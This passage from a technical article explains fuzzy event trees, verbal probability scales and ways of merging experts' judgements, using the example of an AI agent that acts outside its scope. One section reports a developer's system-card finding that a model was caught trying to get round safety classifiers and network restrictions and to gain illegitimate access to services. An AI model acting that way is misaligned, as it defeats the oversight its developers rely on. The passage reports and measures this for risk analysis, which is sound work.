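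These results support the basic idea of a linguistic scale, because they suggest that a word can have a stable, graded meaning for an individual. They give less support to a shared scale, because the meanings differed greatly between people. These differences were stable, so they were not just the result of careless answers.

People can still misread a probability word that has an official definition if they see only the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how the public reads such terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Lay readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word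 brought their readings closer to the definitions.

Analysts can easily apply the second finding by printing the ranges on the questionnaire. Otherwise, an expert may mean something different by "low" than the analyst assumes when converting it to a fuzzy number. Such errors multiply along the chain. However, the participants were not safety engineers, and specialists who share a technical vocabulary may agree more closely on what such words mean.

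The same question arises if a company uses language models to rate steps or summarise experts' comments. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models statements in which a speaker expressed uncertainty and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Most of the models gave broadly human-like numbers. But their answers depended more than people's did on whether the claim was true, which should not matter when the question is about the speaker's opinion. If a model has learned in training that a safeguard is weak, it might therefore misreport the view of an engineer who called the safeguard's failure unlikely.

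In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared models' estimates of probability words with people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English words but not on others, and the results also diverged in Chinese contexts. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so an analyst should check the particular model before relying on its interpretation of a scale.

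### Type-2 fuzzy sets

If people disagree about what "low" means, a triangle with exact grades is too precise. In his 1975 work, Zadeh described a possible remedy, the type-2 fuzzy set, in which the grade of each value is itself fuzzy. The simplest version gives each value an interval of grades, such as 0.5 to 0.67.

*Interval-Valued Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis through Qualitative Data Processing* (Khungla, Singh and Kumar, 2024) uses intervals of this kind for experts who are unsure of the grades. It represents a word with two triangles that have the same peak, one inside the other. For "low", the inner triangle might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and the outer one (0.05, 0.2, 0.5). A probability of 0.3 has grade 0.5 in the inner triangle and (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.67, in the outer one, so its grade in "low" is between 0.5 and about 0.67. To multiply two such numbers, the analyst multiplies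 the inner triangles together and the outer triangles together. The paper applies the method to contaminated chemical cargo and to ships that lose their steering.

An analyst could instead obtain the two boundaries by asking twenty engineers each to draw a curve for "low". The lower boundary would be the smallest grade anyone gave at each probability, and the upper boundary the largest. The gap between them would show how far the engineers disagree about the word, but not who is right. The boundaries would still be exact, and another twenty engineers might produce different ones.

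The extra layer also covers only disagreement about what a word means. Two engineers may agree that "low" means about 0.2 and still disagree about whether the permission check is that reliable. The analyst has to handle that second disagreement when merging the experts' answers.

### Probabilities far below one in ten

The five-term scale suits steps that fail fairly often, but it cannot express a probability of one in a million, which has grade 0 in all five terms. The review's evenly spaced scale gives every value from 0 to 0.05 grade 1 in "very low", so the term fits one in a million and one in twenty equally well, although the second is 50,000 times the first. Adding more terms would help little, because even a scale with 100 equal steps would put everything below 0.01 into its lowest step.

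A logarithmic scale spaces its terms by powers of ten. An analyst might define "very low" as (0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001) and "low" as (0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001), and let the grades rise and fall with the exponent instead of the probability. A probability of about 0.00003 has an exponent of −4.5, halfway between −5 and −4, so it has grade 0.5 in both terms. The error factor works similarly, since a factor of 10 puts the end points one power of ten below and above the median.

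Onisawa's conversion lets experts keep an evenly spaced scale. They rate the possibility of failure from 0 to 1, and a formula turns the rating into a much smaller failure rate. Kabir and Papadopoulos give it in this form, where s is the possibility of failure:

K = 2.301 × ((1 − s) / s)^(1/3)

failure rate = 1 / 10^K

If s is 0, the failure rate is 0. For s = 0.1, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, its cube root is about 2.08, and K is about 4.79. The failure rate is therefore about 0.000016, or 16 in a million.

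| Possibility of failure | K | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.14 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 0.000016 |
| 0.2 | 3.65 | 0.00022 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The constant 2.301 is the logarithm of 200, so a rating in the middle of the scale always becomes a failure rate of one in 200. The formula is the same for a valve, a ship's crew and an AI agent. It also compresses high failure rates into the very top of the scale, so a safeguard that fails about three times in ten would need a possibility of roughly 0.99.

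An analyst therefore needs to know what a scale measures before using the conversion. The terms in the agent example already stand for probabilities, so converting their typical values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would wrongly reduce the combined probability of A, B and C from 0.006 to about three in a trillion. Kabir and Papadopoulos report that reliability engineers use both fuzzy possibilities and fuzzy probabilities, so an analyst could easily convert values that are already probabilities.

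### "Very low" in an AI developer's reports

AI developers publish ratings in similar words. In its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rates alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Alignment risk is the risk that actions contrary to the developer's intentions substantially contribute to significantly harmful outcomes.

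In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used almost the same wording in February. In April, the company released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) again rated the risk "very low" but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same rating in June, with a similar comparison to earlier Sonnet models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's next general report changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

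By Anthropic's own comparisons, the same term therefore covers at least two different levels of risk. The comparisons give the order of the levels but not the size of the gap between them. A reader cannot tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means a risk twice as high or a hundred times as high, or whether the company has partly changed how it uses the words.

The definitions that accompany the ratings mostly define the event being rated. The April update describes the harm as a very large increase in the likelihood of major harms initiated by future AI systems, for example a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It also states that the rating holds for the risk that Anthropic adds and for the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. But neither the update's overall assessment nor the Opus 5 card's section on alignment risk gives a probability,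 range or time period for "very low".

The card is more exact where Anthropic can run a test. One evaluation measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade safety screening. The threshold for "low concern" is success for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Opus 5 succeeded for seven, so anyone with the results can confirm that it fell short of the threshold.

Monitoring inside the company caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and occasionally trying to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). That rate, less than one in 10,000, is far below anything on the five-term scale. But a deployment contains many completions. If each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of such an attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt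 in 1,000 completions would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 0.095, which is a typical "very low" on the scale. A rating therefore needs to state its unit, such as per completion or per deployment.

A published fuzzy scale would show when a label should change. If the logarithmic terms above are treated, purely for illustration, as probabilities per year, a risk of 0.00001 is a perfect example of "very low". If the risk rises to 0.00002, its grade falls to about 0.7 in "very low" and rises to about 0.3 in "low", so "very low, but higher than before" is a fair description. At 0.00005 the grades are about 0.3 and 0.7, and the label should be "low".

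A scale that defined "very low" as a yearly risk between one in a million and one in 10,000 would make the judgement open to dispute. A critic who thinks the yearly risk is 1% can't show that this contradicts "very low", but it does contradict a band that stops at 0.01%. The judgement would be no better informed, since Anthropic has no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and the band could make a guess look like a measurement.

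## Combining several experts' judgements of one step

Experts who share a scale may still choose different terms for the same step. In the agent example, one expert rated steps A, B and C. Suppose the company asks three people about D, the probability that nobody reverses the damage in time once the permission check and monitoring have failed. One answers "low", one "medium" and one "high". The event tree needs one value for D, so the analyst has to combine the answers.

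### The plain average

The simplest method averages the three lowest values, the three most typical values and the three highest values separately.

| Answer | Lowest | Most typical | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The average is "medium", the same as if all three experts had said "medium". But that agreement would give the company a consistent opinion to work with, whereas when the experts are split, at least two of them are probably wrong about how well the company can restore its data, or they understood the question differently.

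The disagreement about D also affects the estimate for the whole chain. With typical values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the earlier steps, the three answers for D give chain probabilities of 0.0012, 0.003 and 0.0048, but using their average gives only 0.003. The width of the averaged fuzzy number does not show the disagreement either, because averaging fuzzy numbers also averages their widths. The averaged number runs from 0.3 to 0.7, while the experts' answers together run from 0.1 to 1.

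### Similarity aggregation

In *Aggregation of fuzzy opinions under group decision making*, Hsu and Chen (1996) proposed giving more weight to experts whose answers resemble the others'. Kabir and Papadopoulos describe a four-step version for triangular fuzzy numbers.

1. Measure the similarity of each pair of answers as 1 minus the average gap between their corners. "Low" and "medium" differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so their similarity is 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. "Medium" and "high" also score 0.73, and "low" and "high" score 0.47.
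2. Average each expert's similarity to the other two. This gives 0.60 for "low", 0.73 for "medium" and 0.60 for "high".
3. Divide each average by their total, 1.93, to get the weights: about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.
4. Multiply each fuzzy number by its weight and add the results. The most typical value is 0.31 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The merged answer is again (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). "Low" and "high" have equal weights and lie equally far from "medium" on opposite sides, so they cancel each other out regardless of the weight of "medium".

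The weights affect the result when two experts agree and one does not. If the experts answer "low", "low" and "high", the weights are about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, and the most typical value is about 0.34, compared with 0.40 for the plain average.

Hsu and Chen's original version measures similarity by overlap. It divides the area that lies under both fuzzy numbers by the area that lies under at least one of them.

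| Answers | Method | Weights | Merged fuzzy number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.70) |
| | Corner gaps | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.70) |
| | Overlap | 0.14, 0.50, 0.36 | (0.34, 0.57, 0.77) |
| Low, low, high | Plain average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.23, 0.40, 0.60) |
| | Corner gaps | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | (0.20, 0.34, 0.54) |
| | Overlap | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | (0.10, 0.20, 0.40) |

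With the overlap measure, the expert who says "high" gets more than twice the weight of the one who says "low", only because the triangle for "high" overlaps the one for "medium" more than the triangle for "low" does. Whoever drew the scale has therefore influenced the experts' weights, probably without meaning to.

Hsu and Chen's method requires every pair of answers to overlap. "Low" and "high" do not, so Hsu and Chen would not have calculated either overlap result. In their example, two experts answer (1, 2, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 9, 10), and neither would accept a merged answer between 4 and 7. Such experts should exchange information and revise their answers through the Delphi method, which collects opinions in several rounds with feedback in between. Chen (1998) later proposed a method that needs neither overlap nor a Delphi round. The corner-gap version also produces an answer in every case,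 so the analyst gets no warning when two experts' answers do not overlap.

Hsu and Chen measure uncertainty by the area under a fuzzy number. In their method, the area under the merged number is a weighted mean of the areas under the individual answers. They regard this as an advantage over two earlier methods that give wider results. For their three sample opinions, the earlier methods gave (1, 2, 4, 6), which stretches from the lowest opinion to the highest, while theirs gave about (1.5, 2.4, 3.5, 5.0). But a narrower result is better only if the experts' agreement justifies it. Stretching the answer for D from the lowest opinion to the highest gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0). This is too wide to be of much use in planning, but it describes the panel more accurately than "medium" does.

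### Whether a dissenter should lose weight

Hsu and Chen state that their method gives less weight to an expert whose answer is far from the others. This can help because the dissenter may have misread the question, for instance by taking "in time" to mean five minutes when the others assumed a day, and one odd answer has a large effect on a panel of three. The rule also treats optimists and pessimists alike. If the answers were "low", "high" and "high", the corner-gap weights would raise the typical value from 0.60 to about 0.66.

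The objection to the similarity formula is that agreement is a sign of accuracy only if the experts reached their views separately. Suppose the two who say "low" have both read the same recovery manual, and the one who says "high" watched a restore fail last month. The two matching answers are then barely more than one opinion, yet the formula gives them extra weight for matching. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes a related distinction between independent experts, who each add information, and experts who interpret the same evidence differently, and recommends a different calculation for each case. The similarity formula uses only the experts' answers, so it treats both cases the same way.

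The analyst can find out why one expert disagrees by asking for reasons before calculating any weights. If the dissenter misread the question, the analyst can ask it again. If the dissenter knows about a failed restore, the other two may change their answers when they hear of it. If they still disagree, the analyst can run the tree a second time with the dissenter's answer. For "low", "low" and "high", the chain's typical probability is about 0.0021 with the merged answer and 0.0048 with the dissenter's.

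### Weighting experts by status or by track record

Many analysts also weight experts by their credentials. Kabir and Papadopoulos reproduce a table that gives up to five points each for professional position, years of experience and education. Suppose a chief engineer with 20 years' experience and a doctorate says "low" and scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. An engineer with 12 years' experience and a master's degree says "medium" and scores 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. An operator with three years' experience and a diploma says "high" and scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Dividing each score by the total of 30 gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

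The analyst then mixes these weights with the similarity weights, using a factor β between 0 and 1:

final weight = β × credential weight + (1 − β) × similarity weight

With β = 0.5, the final weights are about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.24, and D becomes (0.27, 0.45, 0.65). With β = 1, only credentials count, and the typical value is 0.40. The analyst has to choose β because no data determine it.

In this example, the operator may be the one who restores deleted records every week. If so, the table gives the least weight to the person who knows most about step D. Yazdi and Kabir, in *A Fuzzy Bayesian Network approach for Risk Analysis in Process Industries*, consider weights based on experience, job tenure and education insufficiently objective, and instead derive weights from pairwise comparisons between the experts. This makes the judgement more systematic, but the weights still depend on how good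 the experts are thought to be, not on how often they have been right.

Cooke's method, described in Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. One question might be how many of last year's 40 test restores finished within four hours. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so about 18 of 20 true values should fall inside the ranges. One score measures how closely the expert's results match these stated probabilities, and another is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the first score is below a threshold.

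The available evidence favours weighting experts by their test results rather than their status. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated Cooke's weights from some of the test questions in 33 studies and checked them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. However, Cooke was testing his own method, and an earlier check by Robert Clemen on fewer studies found no reliable advantage. These comparisons did not include similarity weights, so they don't show how the fuzzy method would have performed.

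Yazdi and Kabir cite the view that no aggregation method can be shown to be superior to another, which is true unless someone compares the merged answers with known facts. A fuzzy "low" is hard to check this way because nothing specifies how often the true value should lie outside it. To use Cooke's weights with a linguistic scale, an analyst therefore has to ask the experts for numerical ranges on the test questions, then apply the resulting weights to their verbal judgements.

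Suitable test questions are easier to find for some steps of an AI failure chain than for others. The company can use its own records to write questions about the permission check and data recovery. It will have fewer records of how often a newly released agent exceeds its scope, and an expert who is accurate about backups may not be accurate about agents.

### Merging words without probabilities

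Some methods merge the terms directly instead of converting them into probabilities. In the 2-tuple linguistic model, which Herrera and Martínez introduced in 2000, the analyst numbers the terms in order and averages the numbers. The result is the nearest term together with a remainder between −0.5 and 0.5. On the five-term scale, "very low" is 0, "low" 1, "fairly low" 2, "medium" 3 and "high" 4. The answers for D give

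(1 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 2.67

The nearest term is "medium", and the remainder is 2.67 − 3 = −0.33, so the merged answer is (medium, −0.33), a third of a term below "medium". Keeping the remainder avoids a rounding problem that arises when analysts turn a merged fuzzy number back into a word. For example, the plain average of "low", "low" and "high" has a typical value of 0.4, which is halfway between "fairly low" and "medium".

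The calculation treats the terms as evenly spaced, but the typical values on this scale are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Moving from "medium" to "high" adds three times as much probability as moving from "low" to "fairly low", yet each move counts as one term. This is why the 2-tuple for D falls below "medium" although the average of the fuzzy numbers is exactly "medium". The model also doesn't preserve how much the experts disagree. "Very low", "fairly low" and "high" average to 2, the same as three answers of "fairly low".

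Hesitant linguistic term sets, which Rodríguez, Martínez and Herrera proposed in 2012, let an expert choose several neighbouring terms. One expert's judgement that D is "between low and medium" becomes the set {low, fairly low, medium}, and another's "at least medium" becomes {medium, high}. An analyst could merge the two sets by averaging their ends. The lower ends, low (1) and medium (3), average to 2, and the upper ends, medium (3) and high (4), average to 3.5, so the merged answer runs from "fairly low" to halfway between "medium" and "high".

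A hesitant set records one person's doubt, which differs from disagreement between confident people. If the analyst combines three experts' answers of "low", "medium" and "high" into one set, the set must also include "fairly low", which none of them chose.

Both methods suit decisions that only require a ranking, such as which safeguard to repair first. In an event tree, the analyst still has to convert the merged terms into probabilities before multiplying them along a path. The set {low, fairly low, medium} could become the trapezoid (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7), which runs from the bottom of "low" to the top of "medium".

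### Two camps

Experts on AI risk can disagree by far more than the difference between "low" and "high". In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Lohn gives the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group, a 250-fold difference. The institute's summary gives 0.12% and 20%. The figures probably differ because they come from different stages of the project. Part of the gap between the groups depended on the exact question. When participants instead estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median answers were 1% and 32%.

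The sceptics' 0.001 is too low for the five-term scale, so an analyst could instead give each group a triangle that runs from half its typical value to double it. The sceptics' triangle is then (0.0005, 0.001, 0.002), the concerned group's is (0.125, 0.25, 0.5), and their average is about (0.063, 0.126, 0.251). The average's most typical value is about 126 times the sceptics' estimate and half the concerned group's. The merged fuzzy number excludes the sceptics' estimate, which has grade 0, and nearly excludes the concerned group's, which has a grade of about 0.01.

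Similarity weights do not help, because two answers are always equally similar to each other, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Lohn describes logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence. With equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities of a catastrophe, does the same for the two probabilities of no catastrophe, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. This gives about 0.018, a seventh of the plain average, but neither figure is close to what either group believes.

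A compromise also hides the reasons for the disagreement. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle be equally certain that a catastrophe will occur and still arrive at 0.001 and 0.25. In that case, the sceptics would be much more certain that it won't occur, while the concerned group would be almost entirely ignorant. He doubts that this explains the real difference, because the groups found different arguments convincing. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

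Such differences may affect several steps of a failure chain at once. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system. In an event tree, the first belief concerns the step at which an AI system may try to exceed its limits, and the second concerns the step at which people may stop it in time. On a five-point scale of agreement that AI systems can always be switched off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

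Credentials would not show which cluster to trust. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. The safety researchers knew that idea better but were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. An analyst who weights experts by one kind of knowledge therefore favours one cluster. Comparing the number of experts in each cluster is no more reliable, since only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up 9% of respondents.

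When opinions on different steps are correlated like this, merging them one step at a time is misleading. Suppose one camp rates all four steps of the agent example "low" and the other rates them all "high", so that the average at each step is "medium". The table multiplies the lowest, most typical and highest values separately along the chain.

| Rating at every step | Lowest | Most typical | Highest |
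|---|---|---|---|
| Low (first camp) | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0256 |
| High (second camp) | 0.0625 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Medium (merged) | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.24 |

The merged chain gives grade 0 to both 0.0016 and 0.41, the values the two camps consider most typical. Its own typical value is 0.0625, whereas the average of theirs is about 0.21. Merging at each step mixes one camp's answer about the permission check with the other's answer about monitoring, so the result describes a position that nobody on the panel holds.

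The alternative is to run the tree once per camp and report each result. To identify camps, the analyst can list each expert's ratings for all the steps and check whether the same people give the high ratings throughout. If a different person gives the highest rating at each step, merging the ratings one step at a time does less harm.

Two results may be enough for a decision. Suppose a better backup system would halve the probability that D fails. Using the typical values, it would prevent about 0.8 harmful outcomes per 1,000 deployments according to the first camp and about 205 according to the second. If the system is worth buying to prevent 0.8, the camps don't need to agree. Otherwise, the company can look for the step where a test is most likely to change one camp's mind.

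If the company needs a single number, the analyst can combine the camps' final results using weights. Equal weights give a typical probability of about 0.21, and a weight of 0.9 for the first camp gives about 0.04. The answer changes fivefold depending on the weight, so the analyst should publish the weight alongside the two separate estimates.

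## Calculating a fuzzy event tree step by step

After the analyst merges the experts' answers, each step of the agent example has one fuzzy number. The three answers about D averaged to "medium", which is the fourth input but doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

| Step | Term | Lowest, most typical, highest |
|---|---|---|
| A, the agent acts outside its scope | Very low | (0.05, 0.1, 0.2) |
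| B, the permission check fails | Low | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) |
| C, monitoring misses the action | Fairly low | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| D, nobody reverses the damage in time | Medium | (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) |

Multiplying the four most typical values gives 0.003, as in the ordinary event tree. But each triangle also contains less typical values, and the analyst needs a rule for working out what they imply for the chain.

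### The extension principle

Zadeh's extension principle turns any calculation with ordinary numbers into one with fuzzy numbers. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) illustrates it by adding two small fuzzy numbers. These could stand for the minutes an attacker needs for two tasks. The first takes 2 minutes (grade 0.4) or 3 minutes (grade 1), and the second 5 minutes (grade 1) or 6 (grade 0.6).

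| Total | Ways to reach it | Grade of each way | Grade of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 + 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 + 6, or 3 + 5 | 0.4, or 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 + 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A combination is only as acceptable as its least acceptable part, so its grade is the smaller of the two grades. If several combinations give the same total, the total takes the highest of their grades, because one fully acceptable way of reaching 8 minutes is enough to make 8 minutes fully acceptable.

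For the failure chain, the rule is:

grade of x = the largest value of min(grade of a, grade of b, grade of c, grade of d), over all a, b, c and d with a × b × c × d = x

The minimum applies only to the grades. The analyst still multiplies the probabilities themselves.

The chain probability x = 0.0108 can be reached as 0.18 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5. These values have grades 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in their triangles, so the combination has the lowest of these grades, 0.2. The same product can be reached as 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6, where all four grades are 0.5. No other combination has a higher grade, because moving one value closer to its peak lowers the product, and another value must then move further from its own peak to restore it. The chain probability 0.0108 therefore has grade 0.5.

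### Alpha-cuts and interval multiplication

Nobody could search through all the combinations for every possible x. Alpha-cuts make the search unnecessary. An alpha-cut is the interval of all values whose grade is at least alpha, and for a triangle (a, b, c) it runs

from a + alpha × (b − a) to c − alpha × (c − b)

At alpha 0.5, for example, A runs from 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 to 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Every number has a grade of at least 0, so a cut at alpha 0 would include all of them, and analysts use the range between the two outer corners instead.

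A chain probability has a grade of 0.5 or more if it is the product of four step probabilities that each have a grade of 0.5 or more. Multiplying the lower ends of the four steps' ranges at that grade gives the lowest such chain probability, and multiplying the upper ends gives the highest. The same method works for every other grade.

| Alpha | A | B | C | D | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
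| 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0003 to 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 to 0.175 | 0.125 to 0.35 | 0.225 to 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.0006 to 0.0179 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0011 to 0.0108 |
| 0.75 | 0.0875 to 0.125 | 0.175 to 0.25 | 0.275 to 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0019 to 0.0060 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

At alpha 0.5, the experts' words are compatible with about 1 to 11 harmful outcomes per 1,000 deployments. At alpha 0, the upper end of the range is 93 times the lower end, although it is at most four times the lower end for any single step.

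Many analysts save time by multiplying only the corners and treating the result, (0.0003, 0.003, 0.028), as a triangle. The corners are correct, but the true sides are curved. At alpha 0.5, the triangle runs from 0.0017 to 0.0155, whereas the correct interval is 0.0011 to 0.0108. Both ends are too high, the upper one by more than 40%. As alpha rises from 0, all four upper ends shrink at once, so their product falls steeply at first and more slowly later, curving below the straight side of the triangle.

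Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) note in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* that such shortcuts generally overestimate the probability of failure. This errs on the side of caution, but there is no guaranteed limit on the size of the error.

### The success branches

A full event tree also needs the probability that each safeguard works, which is 1 minus the probability that it fails. The subtraction swaps the ends of the interval, because the lowest probability of failure gives the highest probability of success. The permission check's failure probability, B, is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), so its success probability is (0.6, 0.8, 0.9).

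The analyst can now calculate all five end states.

| End state | Calculation | Most typical | Range at alpha 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its scope | 1 − A | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| The permission check stops the action | A × (1 − B) | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Monitoring catches the action | A × B × (1 − C) | 0.014 | 0.0025 to 0.064 |
| The company reverses the damage | A × B × C × (1 − D) | 0.003 | 0.0003 to 0.028 |
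| Harm follows | A × B × C × D | 0.003 | 0.0003 to 0.028 |

The most typical values of the five end states add up to 1, but the lower ends add up to 0.83 and the upper ends to 1.25. This is because the end states don't all reach their lower or upper ends at the same values of A, B, C and D. For example, the agent is most likely to stay within its scope (0.95) if A is 0.05, but the permission check is most likely to stop an out-of-scope action (0.18) if A is 0.2. For any single choice of A, B, C and D, the five end states add up to exactly 1.

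Adding the ends of separately calculated intervals can therefore give the wrong range. For the probability that a deployment causes no harm, adding the first four rows gives 0.83 to 1.22, which includes impossible values above 1. Subtracting the last row from 1 gives the correct range, 0.972 to 0.9997.

### Reducing the result to one number

Managers often want one figure, for instance to rank this chain against others. Defuzzification produces it, commonly by finding the centre of gravity, the point where the fuzzy number would balance if its shape were cut out of cardboard. The analyst takes evenly spaced probabilities, multiplies each by its grade, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the grades.

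The chain's centre of gravity is about 0.009, three times the single-number result of 0.003. It is higher because the fuzzy number extends 0.025 above its peak but only 0.0027 below it, which puts about 85% of its area to the right of 0.003.

Multiplication produces this skew even when the inputs are symmetric. If each of four steps were (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), their product would range from 0.0001 to 0.0081 with a peak at 0.0016. Three of the triangles in the agent example are also skewed to the right, which adds to the effect.

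Other methods give different figures for the same fuzzy number. Abdelgawad's thesis on construction projects, *Hybrid Decision Support System for Risk Criticality Assessment and Risk Analysis* (2011), describes the mean of maximum, which averages only the values with the highest grade. The chain has one such value, so the result is 0.003. In *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis* (2011), Ferdous, Khan and colleagues prefer a weighted average because it is easy to compute. Weighting each end of the five cuts above by its alpha gives an average of about 0.005.

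The centre of gravity also depends on the scale, and drops to about 0.0033 if the analyst plots the grades on a logarithmic probability scale. The threefold increase therefore comes largely from using a linear scale, so a report that gives the figure 0.009 should also state the method and the scale.

Some analysts defuzzify each step first and then multiply ordinary numbers. The centre of gravity of a triangle is the average of its corners, which gives 0.117, 0.233, 0.333 and 0.5 for the four steps. Multiplying these gives 0.0045 for the chain. This method is quick, but it discards the range. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues point out that fuzzy numbers then serve only to convert and merge the experts' opinions, and that the analyst learns nothing about the uncertainty of the whole system.

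Suppose the company tests its backups so thoroughly that it knows D is exactly 0.5. The outer range of the chain narrows from 0.0003–0.028 to 0.0005–0.02. The defuzzify-first result stays at 0.0045, so it does not show that the tests reduced the company's uncertainty.

### Random draws instead of intervals

An analyst could instead treat each triangle as a probability distribution, in which values near the peak are most likely. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each step, multiplies the four values and repeats this thousands of times.

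If the draws are independent, the average result is the product of the four averages, 0.0045. This matches the figure from defuzzifying first because a triangle's centre of gravity is also the mean of a distribution with that shape. About nine in ten results would lie between roughly 0.002 and 0.009, a much narrower range than 0.0003 to 0.028.

The range is narrower because high and low draws partly cancel each other out. A draw for A exceeds 0.15 about one time in six. Draws for B and C exceed 0.3 and 0.4 equally often, and a draw for D exceeds 0.6 one time in eight. All four draws are this high only about once in 1,728 rounds. But the fuzzy calculation gives the combination of 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 a grade of 0.5, the same grade each value has separately.

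The gap between the two methods' ranges grows as the chain gets longer. If the chain had four more steps with the same triangles, the ratio of the fuzzy number's upper end to its lower end would rise from 93 to about 8,700. The same ratio for the simulation's 90% range would rise only from about 4.5 to about 9.

Neither assumption is always right. If the same engineer rated all four steps and is generally too optimistic, her errors won't cancel, and the independent draws will understate the uncertainty. If four teams tested the steps separately, their estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by the largest possible amount. An analyst who suspects shared errors can also keep the simulation and make the draws rise and fall together.

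Ferdous and colleagues used both methods on an event tree for a large release of liquefied petroleum gas, which they expected 68 times per million years. They gave the gas a 0.9 probability of igniting and, if it ignited, a 0.1 probability of exploding. Multiplying these single numbers gives about 6.1 explosions per million years. The simulation, with triangular distributions and 5,000 rounds, gave a 90% interval of 2.0 to 10.2. For the fuzzy version they replaced the figures with words, "moderately high" for ignition and "moderately low" for explosion, so the widths of the two results are not comparable. They recommend simulation when analysts know the distributions reasonably well, but doubt that it is the best choice otherwise.

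### Why the minimum gives 0.1

The minimum rule for grades would give the chain a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.003, and adding safeguards may not lower it. Suppose the company adds ten safeguards, each of which fails half the time even after all the earlier ones have failed. The typical probability of harm falls from 0.003 to about 0.000003, but the minimum stays at 0.1 because only a step with a value below 0.1 can lower it.

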